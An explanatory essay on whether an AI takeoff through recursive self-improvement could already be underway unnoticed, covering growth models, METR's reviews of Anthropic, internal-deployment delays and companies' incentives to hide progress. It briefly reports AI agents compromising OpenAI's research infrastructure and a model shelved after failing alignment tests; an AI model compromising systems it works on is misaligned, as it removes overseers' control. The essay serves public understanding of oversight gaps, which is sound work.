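# Could an AI takeoff already be underway without anyone being able to tell?

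## What a takeoff is and what it would mean to miss one

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems do more of the work of improving AI. The idea is about sixty years old, but it has recently become a practical question because the companies that build the most capable systems now use them to write code and run experiments for the next ones. Much of that work happens out of public view, on models that nobody outside the company has tried. In principle, a takeoff could therefore begin before most people could know about it.

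The argument behind the idea comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than people are and "could design even better machines", which would be better designers again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He favoured building the machine, and his abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early.

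Good's argument depends on the process repeating. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers restates it as a sequence in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. Good started the sequence with a machine that is already better than everyone at everything, and it is hard to imagine its engineers failing to notice. But the sequence could also start with a system that is merely useful to AI researchers and helps them build a slightly more useful one, and so on. People could do most of the work for a long time, and the process would have no obvious start date.

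Writers usually call the loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones, recursive self-improvement, but they define the term differently. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, defines it broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the loop only multiplies the speed of progress by some amount or soon dies out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says of this, "We are not there yet". Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement was the main thing driving AI forward. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that he meant AI's growing ability to build the next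 generation of AI. Both statements can be true because the term means something different in each.

The wide sense is safer for anyone trying to spot a takeoff, because a person who waits for full autonomy may wait too long. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, raised this problem in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found, among other faults, that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI research speeding up substantially before AI could do all of it.

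"Takeoff" also has a looser use. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, explained it to readers of *Fortune* as the moment when AI begins to self-improve, and mentioned the debate over whether it would be slow or fast. Because the process starts gradually, a change of pace is easier to look for than a single moment. Suppose the best models gain 10 points a year on some fixed scale of ability. After ten years they are 100 points better, but their progress has not accelerated. If the yearly gains are instead 10, 10, 15 and 25, the models are only 60 points better after four years, but their progress has sped up. Detecting acceleration therefore requires comparing gains over time, which can't be done by studying only what the newest model can do.

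A takeoff in this sense is also smaller than the "singularity" of popular writing. *Against the singularity hypothesis* breaks that idea into three parts: a quantity (in this case, intelligence), a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that the acceleration will bring a discontinuity in human history. One can believe in the acceleration and doubt the discontinuity, since a takeoff might double the speed of progress for a year and then peter out.

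Missing a takeoff would still matter, mostly because people would have less time than they thought. Ord argues that a fast loop would probably speed up the development of AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to understand and respond. Bigger jumps between released models would remove the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately capable systems. A company's lead of a few months over its rival would become a much larger gap in capability. These problems get worse when people plan on the old pace. For example, a team might allow a year for safety work before the next big step without realizing that the pace has doubled and it has only six months.

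### Four claims

Arguments about whether a takeoff has begun often run together four claims.

1. AI helps with AI research.
2. AI progress is faster than it used to be.
3. AI's help is the reason that it is faster.
4. The loop now sustains itself, so that progress would go on accelerating with no more chips and no more human researchers.

A takeoff requires AI to speed up AI progress. This feedback loop does not have to sustain itself. If it does, the usual term is a software intelligence explosion.

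AI clearly helps with AI research. Ord's examples go back to 2016, when researchers used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks. Anthropic reports that its engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But code is an input to research, and a company could write eight times as much without improving its models any faster if a shortage of code had never limited its progress.

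Showing that progress has sped up requires measurements of capability from before and after, on a scale that has stayed the same. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tests for acceleration on four public measures. It fits several curves to past data, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and compares how well each one predicts data that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, driven by the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new method like this can speed up progress whether people or AI came up with it, so even good evidence of acceleration doesn't show that AI caused it.

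The cause of a speed-up is harder to identify because several inputs change at once. In any given year, a leading AI company is likely to buy more chips, hire more people and pick up ideas from elsewhere, while its own models also become more helpful. To work out how much of a speed-up is due to AI, an investigator has to estimate what the other inputs contributed and subtract it, but companies closely guard the figures needed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the closest thing to such an estimate, METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace, mostly because of AI.

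Even if we knew that AI was causing faster progress, we would not know whether the loop sustains itself. Suppose AI's help adds 8 points to the next model, 4 to the one after that, then 2, then 1, and so on. AI speeds up progress every time, but the extra gains never total more than 16 points. If the gains were instead 8, 10 and then 13 points, the loop would be getting stronger. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives a reason to expect the shrinking series: as AI gets better, each further improvement may take more effort, and the extra effort may use up the extra ability. An observer could hardly tell from the first one or two gains which series was under way.

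Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes full automation of AI research from an intelligence explosion. METR's finding made him think it considerably more likely that AI will soon fully automate AI research. It did less to make him expect an intelligence explosion, which depends on whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating with compute (the computing power companies use to train models, run experiments and run finished products) held fixed. He writes that this "could still go either way." He adds that full automation would make progress much faster even if progress did not then keep accelerating.

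One can, then, consistently accept that AI does a great deal of AI research and deny that progress is about to run away. *Lossy self-improvement* takes this position. It argues that models become central to building new models, but that waste and repetition grow as developers add agents and compute, and that in retrospect the trend looks closer to linear than exponential. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts a later step, arguing that even fully automating AI research would not be sufficient for superintelligence.

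### Who could notice

Whether a takeoff would go undetected depends on who is looking. Staff at the laboratory are best placed to notice one. They work with models months before anyone else does, and they know how much compute went into each one and how their own daily work has changed. If they miss a takeoff, it is because they misread evidence they already had or because nobody put it together.

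A takeoff could plausibly go unnoticed. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. Even with full access to its own data, Anthropic could not say with confidence whether the speed-up had reached a factor of two.

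An outside evaluator can miss a takeoff by seeing the wrong part of the evidence or by coming too late. It sees only what the company agrees to show. At Anthropic, Lorica writes, a small METR team spent 11 weeks with internal performance data on released and unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published its findings in November, nearly four months later, even though the company had invited it in.

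An evaluator may also find something and be unable to share the evidence for it. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. By METR's account, much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

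A government may be no better placed than the public to detect a takeoff. Chan and Huamani point out that most of what anyone knows about the technology and its risks has come from the AI companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, in the week of METR's report, Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. An official who relied on that filing would have learned this at the same time as investors. A government also has to know early enough, and with enough confidence, to justify acting, so a takeoff that officials can confirm only afterwards has, for their purposes, gone undetected.

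Outsiders have to rely on released models, published test scores, revenue figures and whatever else the companies announce. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd tried to detect a speed-up from this kind of material, but Anthropic's index of model capability differed from Epoch AI's, and he couldn't get a clear explanation of why. His best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on high-end mathematics. Outsiders can learn more when an evaluator publishes its findings. Without seeing the redacted evidence, Cotra compared METR's report with Anthropic's written policy and concluded that the company had probably already crossed the policy's threshold.

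People in the AI industry announce takeoffs fairly freely, so the public's main difficulty is telling a correct announcement from an advertisement.

### Disagreement about the present

The best-known announcement came in June 2025, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started", though he called the current state only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Kahn reports that some readers accused him of shameless hype. Altman's evidence was that scientists said they were two or three times more productive. This suggests that AI helps with research, but it is only weak evidence that AI progress had sped up.

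In *Automating AI Research*, an essay from May 2026, Jack Clark argued mainly from public information, although as a co-founder of Anthropic he could see much more. He thought AI was already "massively speeding up" the people who develop it but could not yet invent radical new ideas. He put the chance of AI research with no human involvement at 30% by 2027 and 60% or more by the end of 2028. Most of his evidence is rising scores on tests of coding and research engineering. These scores are evidence of how much of the work AI could take over, but only indirect evidence of how fast AI research as a whole is moving.

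Others, such as the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, see AI as a familiar kind of technological growth. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) explains that they compare it to electricity, the car and the internet. They describe it as a "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". The comparison with electricity is compatible with AI writing most of the code at an AI company, since power stations run on electrical equipment too. It is much harder to reconcile with a loop that keeps accelerating by itself.

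## When AI-assisted research becomes self-sustaining

The loop sustains itself only if better AI adds research labour faster than further improvements get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a toy example. In the example, AI does all AI research and the number of chips never changes. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so the first doubling takes two months. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, two researchers need three months for the second doubling and four researchers need four and a half months for the third. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last, so the loop does not sustain itself.

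Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before. The second doubling then takes a month and a half, the third takes about five weeks, and the loop explodes. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The outcome depends on whether the work needed for a doubling more than doubles each time the workforce doubles.

Most models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it as

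dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of AI technology, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. R is the amount of research being done at a given moment, and δ (delta) is a constant that converts research into progress. λ (lambda), which lies between 0 and 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 1, doubling the research doubles the speed of progress; if λ is 0.5, it makes progress only about 40% faster. β (beta), which is greater than 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If A doubles while R stays the same, the growth rate of A falls by a factor of 2^β.

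When people do all the research, R rises only if companies hire more of them, but when AI does the research, R rises with A. Ord works through the simplest case, in which AI does everything and A measures how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller.

Forethought expresses this condition as a number, r, the returns to software research. It is how many times AI software doubles each time cumulative research doubles, and it equals λ/β in the equation above. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady exponential rate if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1.

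Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. For image recognition, Forethought cites a median estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For computer chess, the central estimate is 0.8. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software as a whole was 1 to 4. They cut this to 0.5 to 2 to allow for the fixed number of chips, a range that includes both progress fizzling out and an explosion.

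### Two conditions instead of one

Counting researchers in this way treats quantity as a substitute for quality. As Tadepalli points out, it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore divides AI research into tasks and separates two ways AI can improve: capability, the share of tasks it can do at all, and efficiency, its output on those tasks per unit of compute. In the model, the numbers of human researchers and chips stay fixed, and extra output on one task can't fully make up for a shortage on another.

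Making AI more efficient can't sustain explosive progress by itself. Suppose AI does 90% of research work using almost no compute, and people have to do the other 10%. If every task is indispensable, research can go at most ten times as fast as it did with people alone, and only once all the researchers have moved to the remaining 10%. Teaching AI to do more tasks isn't enough by itself either. The same chips have to be spread over more tasks, so the AI workforce doesn't grow, while ideas keep getting harder to find.

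The model therefore has two returns. Efficiency returns measure how many times the supply of AI labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Tasks that still need people put a ceiling on research, and capability returns measure how many times that ceiling doubles for each such doubling. Whether progress accelerates in the long run depends on the smaller return, so both must exceed 1.

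To estimate efficiency returns, Tadepalli compares the growth of AI efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with the growth of staff at leading laboratories, about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 0.92 to 0.86, or 1.07. The capability estimate starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to extra compute, and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. This gives a capability estimate of 3.45.

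All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for them.

| | Baseline | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the inputs come from ranges meant to span the published evidence. A firmer result is that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since it had the smaller return in 80% of simulations. Better data on efficiency would also help most. Published estimates of how fast it improves differ by a factor of ten, and knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model.

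I would not lean on the capability figure.

The calculation behind it assumes that only length makes a task hard for AI. METR acknowledges that its test tasks have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, which real work often lacks.

The model also includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. It omits the compute for training new models and for running experiments, and Tadepalli considers compute for experiments one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. These omissions could make an explosion look too easy. The model could also make an explosion look too hard, because it assumes that people always do some share of the work, which rules out full automation, and it treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any human as only a more efficient AI.

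### Why an explosion and a fizzle start out alike

Tadepalli's long-run result shows how slowly accelerating and slowing growth can diverge. Each extra 1% of cumulative research, after allowing for duplication, changes the growth rate of AI technology by r − 1 percent, where r is the smaller of the two returns. If r is 1.07, doubling cumulative research multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.07, an increase of about 5%. If r is 0.9, it multiplies the growth rate by 2^−0.1, a decrease of about 7%. A growth rate of 50% a year would become about 52% in the first case and 47% in the second.

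After five doublings the figures would be about 64% and 35%, a difference people could hardly miss. But five doublings mean 32 times as much cumulative research. As a rough guide, if research effort grows as fast as laboratory staff numbers recently have, cumulative research doubles about every ten months, so five doublings take about four years.

Early progress is even harder to interpret, because automation speeds it up at first whether or not the loop can sustain itself. Forethought guesses that full automation might cut the time AI software takes to double from about six months to one or two. Even if r were only 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, so that each doubling took 35% longer than the last, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year, and an observer could easily mistake that for an explosion.

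The opposite mistake is also possible, because a loop can sustain itself for a while and then stop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call these episodes growth spurts. They expect AI to help with some parts of model-building much more than others. For example, it might be very good at speeding up the low-level code that runs on chips. But if that code already achieves half its maximum efficiency, it can become at most twice as efficient, and after that, progress depends on the parts where AI helps less.

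Ord points out that each cycle of AI helping to build better AI takes time, since a new model may need months of training before it can help build the next. If the cycle can't shrink below some minimum length, progress can still grow faster than exponentially, but it can't reach infinity at a finite date the way it does in the simpler equations. Evidence also arrives only once per cycle, so a six-month cycle gives two observations a year.

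### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also try to measure the loop's current strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. By their figures, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so a given proportional gain in efficiency takes about the same proportional increase in research. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. For that gain to produce another of the same size, the 6.5 points must make research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive with each point.

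So far AI seems to have contributed less than that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which averages about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But AI was becoming more useful over this period, so the newest models may add more than the average. They conclude that the loop is not currently self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

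Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) agree in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, and add that newer systems are probably approaching it. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. Their assessment is consistent with Tadepalli's 49%, which concerns where the loop leads in the long run. It is also consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, since a loop below the threshold still speeds up progress.

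### What could stop the loop

Testing new ideas for training AI takes compute. If millions of AI systems doing research share the chips that a few thousand people used before, most of them may be unable to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far extra labour can make up for scarce compute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on staff, wages, compute and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the mix of labour and compute changed with their relative price.

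Whitfill and Wu's answer depended on how they measured compute. When they used all research compute as the input, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58. Anything above 1 means that labour can readily replace compute, so an explosion is possible. When they instead used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest models, the elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The data are too thin to choose between these results, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. But the comparison does show that the possibility of an explosion depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

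Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and that AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully and stop the unpromising ones early. It adds that people can extrapolate from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

The reply that experiments will need less compute is weaker than it looks because, as Whitfill and Wu note, better algorithms also increase the effective size of the largest models in the same proportion. A company can therefore run no more experiments at that scale than before. Extrapolating from smaller experiments has a similar problem. If researchers can learn from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many, but they get that benefit only once. They would have to learn from ever smaller experiments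 to keep the loop going.

Another objection is that some tasks will be hard to automate, such as devising whole research programmes or operating data centres. Tadepalli's model partly answers this. In the model, research can become self-sustaining even if people keep some of the work indefinitely, provided that their share shrinks fast enough. It is unclear whether it will. Chan and colleagues say there is no empirical data on which tasks are likely to stay difficult or how much they would slow progress.

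Estimates of r already allow for diminishing returns, and most of the central estimates are above 1. But they come from years when compute was growing quickly, and each increase may have given researchers a fresh set of easy improvements. With a fixed number of chips, those easy improvements would run out. Eth and Davidson accept that this could make diminishing returns much steeper. They also accept that r must eventually fall, because what software can do on given hardware is limited, but they see no good reason why the limit should lie just above human ability.

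Even a loop that overcame all these obstacles might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms, a task whose results a computer can quickly check, but not at most other valuable work. Progress inside the laboratory could then speed up without a matching speedup in the wider economy.

### Why more data may not settle the dispute

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought together people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society to discuss the automation of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views tended to fall into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. The workshop found that new data might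 not settle the disagreement, because each group would interpret it through different assumptions about how AI research works.

For example, models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that the models would catch up as soon as the tools improved. Evidence of rapid automation can also be read both ways. Someone who expects fast progress could take a rising share of automated tasks as a sign that the remaining tasks will be automated sooner, while someone who expects slow progress could argue that AI is only getting through the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and will reach the next obstacle sooner.

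Both sides can defend these readings because, as Toner and colleagues observe, a bottleneck that nobody has seen may not exist or may not yet have started to slow progress. The growth model is ambiguous in the same way, since an early speed-up can occur whether r is above or below 1.

Some measurements would be more useful than others. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether human researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do as it takes over their old tasks. To test the compute bottleneck, Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Because that would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The people best placed to answer work inside the AI companies. If doubling the researchers alone would add almost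 nothing, a surge of AI labour probably wouldn't add much either.

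## The delay between internal use and public release

A company's use of a model in its own work, before or without releasing it, is usually called internal deployment. The longer a model stays internal, the later outsiders can notice that progress has sped up.

### From training to release

A company first trains a model on a huge body of text, then improves it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. Outsiders normally see none of this, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) charts how much computing power OpenAI's researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra, a class of models, in July and August 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks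 on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI published the chart on 6 September.

Staff can start using a model long before the company is ready to sell it. Toner and colleagues report that, at the CSET workshop, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. This feedback loop doesn't require customers, and it may not require finished safety measures either. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that companies have often lacked safeguards for the models they use internally.

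Before a model is released, outsiders depend on leaks, remarks by employees, and the few evaluators who have access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, and METR could read the models' written reasoning. The companies had no editorial control over the public report, but they could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed.

The company also tests the model to decide whether to release it, and the results can change who may use it internally. On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it confined the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week the computing power allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by 59%. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models. A company can therefore hold a model back while its research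 continues, although one week of computing data isn't enough to tell whether the research was as productive as before.

Outsiders usually learn the test results when the company announces the model. The US government may learn more beforehand. President Trump has signed an order setting up voluntary evaluation and early access, according to *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer.

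An AI company decides what to release and to whom. Independent researchers can run their own tests if anyone can buy access, but if only selected customers can, everyone else has to rely on the company's figures and those customers' reports. The company can also sell a weaker version. A PhD student interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected companies to keep their largest models and distil them, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Tests of the public product would then give only a lower limit on what the company's models can do. If the company never releases a model, outsiders may never learn that it existed.

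### How long the delay has been

For GPT-4, Field and colleagues note, OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before release.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It has published a chart that marks the start of internal access to Mythos separately from the release. In March it also polled 130 of its staff, apparently about Mythos. If so, staff had the model at least one to five weeks before the announcement, depending on when in March the poll took place.

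The announcement did not end the delay for most people, because Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* relayed reports that even within the US government, the National Security Agency was using the model while CISA, which helps defend civilian networks, had no access. Customers later got a related model called Fable.

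The Mythos case also shows that a jump in capability can be missing from public releases. On Anthropic's capability index, Mythos gained about as much in the two months after Claude Opus 4.6 as earlier models had gained in six. Nine days after announcing Mythos, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which fit the earlier, slower trend. Anyone who plotted only the publicly available models would have seen no change of pace. Anthropic attributed the jump to human research, so it was not evidence of a takeoff, but a jump caused by AI could be missing from public releases in the same way.

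OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved its planned October release after the model fell short in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Because a shelved model has no release date, the average delay for released models leaves out the cases in which outsiders would have waited longest.

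Toner and colleagues propose that companies disclose the gap between their best internal and best public models. Their proposal gives no figure for the gap, and nobody else seems to have published one. In the known cases, the delay seems to have ranged from a few weeks to half a year. There are too few cases to establish what is usual, let alone whether the delay is getting longer.

News about how companies use their models also arrives late. Until June 2026, the AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August the agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and OpenAI published that figure three weeks later. By November it had risen to 5.7, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), so even this fairly prompt disclosure was soon out of date.

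### When a delay hides a speed-up

If outsiders always see a model four months after the company starts using it, they are four months of progress behind at the company's earlier pace. If that pace doubles and stays doubled for four months, the company makes what used to be eight months of progress before outsiders see any of it. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. With the same four-month delay, outsiders would be behind by between five months and a year of progress at the earlier pace.

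The gap grows between releases. If a company releases a new model every two months, each after four months of internal use, the public is four months behind on release day and six months behind just before the next release. If progress were twice as fast as before, that lag would equal eight to twelve months of progress at the old pace.

If companies always release models four months after they begin using them internally, the public sees evidence of a speed-up four months late, but that evidence is no weaker. For the first four months after the pace of progress doubles, outsiders still see models from before the change. After that, the public models improve twice as fast as they used to.

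A growing delay makes a company's progress look slower than it is. If the delay lengthens by *g* months every month, the public sees only 1 − *g* months of the company's work each month, so the apparent pace is 1 − *g* times the true one. A delay that grows by half a month every month would cancel out a doubling of the true pace. A shrinking delay can make steady progress look like acceleration. The table shows what outsiders would see over one year, assuming that any doubling began at least four months earlier.

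| True pace | Delay during the year | Company's work that reaches the public | Pace outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | Steady at 4 months | 12 months' worth | Old pace |
| Double | Steady at 4 months | 12 months' worth | Double |
| Double | Grows from 4 to 10 months | 6 months' worth | Old pace |
| Old pace | Shrinks from 4 months to 1 | 15 months' worth | 1.25 times the old pace |

Toner and colleagues warn that faster research may widen the capability gap between the best internal and best public systems. But the gap can widen without a longer delay. In the first example, it doubled while the delay stayed at four months. Outsiders can't tell whether companies are holding models back for longer unless they know when internal use began.

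To keep hiding a doubled pace by delaying releases, a company would have to keep lengthening the delay, which would reach 16 months after two years. This would be hard if a rival had sped up just as much but kept its delay at four months, because the rival would by then be selling models a year newer. But a company that sped up alone could release models at the old pace, stay level with its rivals and let its private lead grow. Competition therefore does little to stop a company from hiding its progress when it has pulled ahead of the others, which is when outsiders would most want to know.

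### What researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, and most of the rest were academics. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

The researchers were less united on whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the twenty who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on things like a company's culture or government intervention.

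The interviews are a useful record of how informed people reason, but a poor basis for a forecast. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and the sample was not random. An AI model, Claude, sorted the answers into categories. The interviews are also more than a year old. AI systems have since passed some of the milestones the researchers named, according to The Attack Surface, a newsletter by one of the study's authors.

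The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a released model would help competitors. Another reason, given in ten, was the shortage of computing power, since chips that serve customers can't run research at the same time. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, a company might earn more in the long run by using its best model to develop the next one than by selling access to it. Six interviews included security concerns, such as the worry that others would copy or misuse a released model.

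On the other side, interviewees in ten interviews cited the need for money as a reason to release models. A startup founder thought people overrate the chance that companies will keep models secret, because holding one back is expensive and the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year". In seven interviews, interviewees raised the possibility that governments would step in. One researcher thought the FBI would raid a company that kept such a system to itself. Others expected evaluations and mandatory access for government agencies. Interviewees in four interviews mentioned the value of selling to customers who know fields the AI companies don't, and those in three doubted that companies could keep their advantages to themselves, given staff turnover, spying and parallel discoveries.

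### Reasons to hide progress and reasons to advertise it

The need for revenue gives a developer a strong reason to release something, but a weaker reason to release its best model, because customers only need a product that beats the alternatives. The developer may earn most of the money by selling a distilled version while keeping the original for internal use. The shortage of chips also favors releasing the distilled version, which needs less computing power and can therefore serve more customers with the same hardware.

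But investors and recruits need evidence that a company is moving fast, and companies supply it. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Richard Socher's company Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. It also reports that Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. A company can hardly recruit or raise money for such a programme while denying that it exists. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that Anthropic showed potential investors a slide about its pretraining, the first large stage of training a model. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* recounts that OpenAI told the public, when it announced GPT-5.3-Codex, that the model had helped build itself.

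Boasts like these make it hard to hide that AI is speeding up research, but they don't let outsiders measure by how much. Details that would help outsiders measure the pace would often help rivals match it, which is the reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's evidence. OpenAI promises to keep reporting its progress towards recursive self-improvement, but says it will balance this against protecting security and proprietary information. Laws and voluntary commitments require some disclosure, but the overall trend has been towards less. Stanford's index of how much companies disclose about their models fell from 58 to 40, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

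Political considerations could lead a company either to hide a takeoff or to announce it. Announcing it might invite regulation, or something the company would consider worse, such as the government taking a stake in it. Transformer reports that senior officials in the Trump administration have discussed acquiring stakes in major AI companies. But a company that wants governments to act has a reason to publicise its progress. Anthropic, for example, warned about recursive self-improvement while calling for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. A company caught hiding a takeoff might also face a harsher response than one that announced it.

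Employees make complete secrecy harder. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed a public letter asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) takes the letter to imply that these companies are close to fully automating AI research. With that many people willing to sign, a company would struggle to hide a dramatic change for long. A doubling in the pace of research would be easier to miss, because most employees see only their own part of the work.

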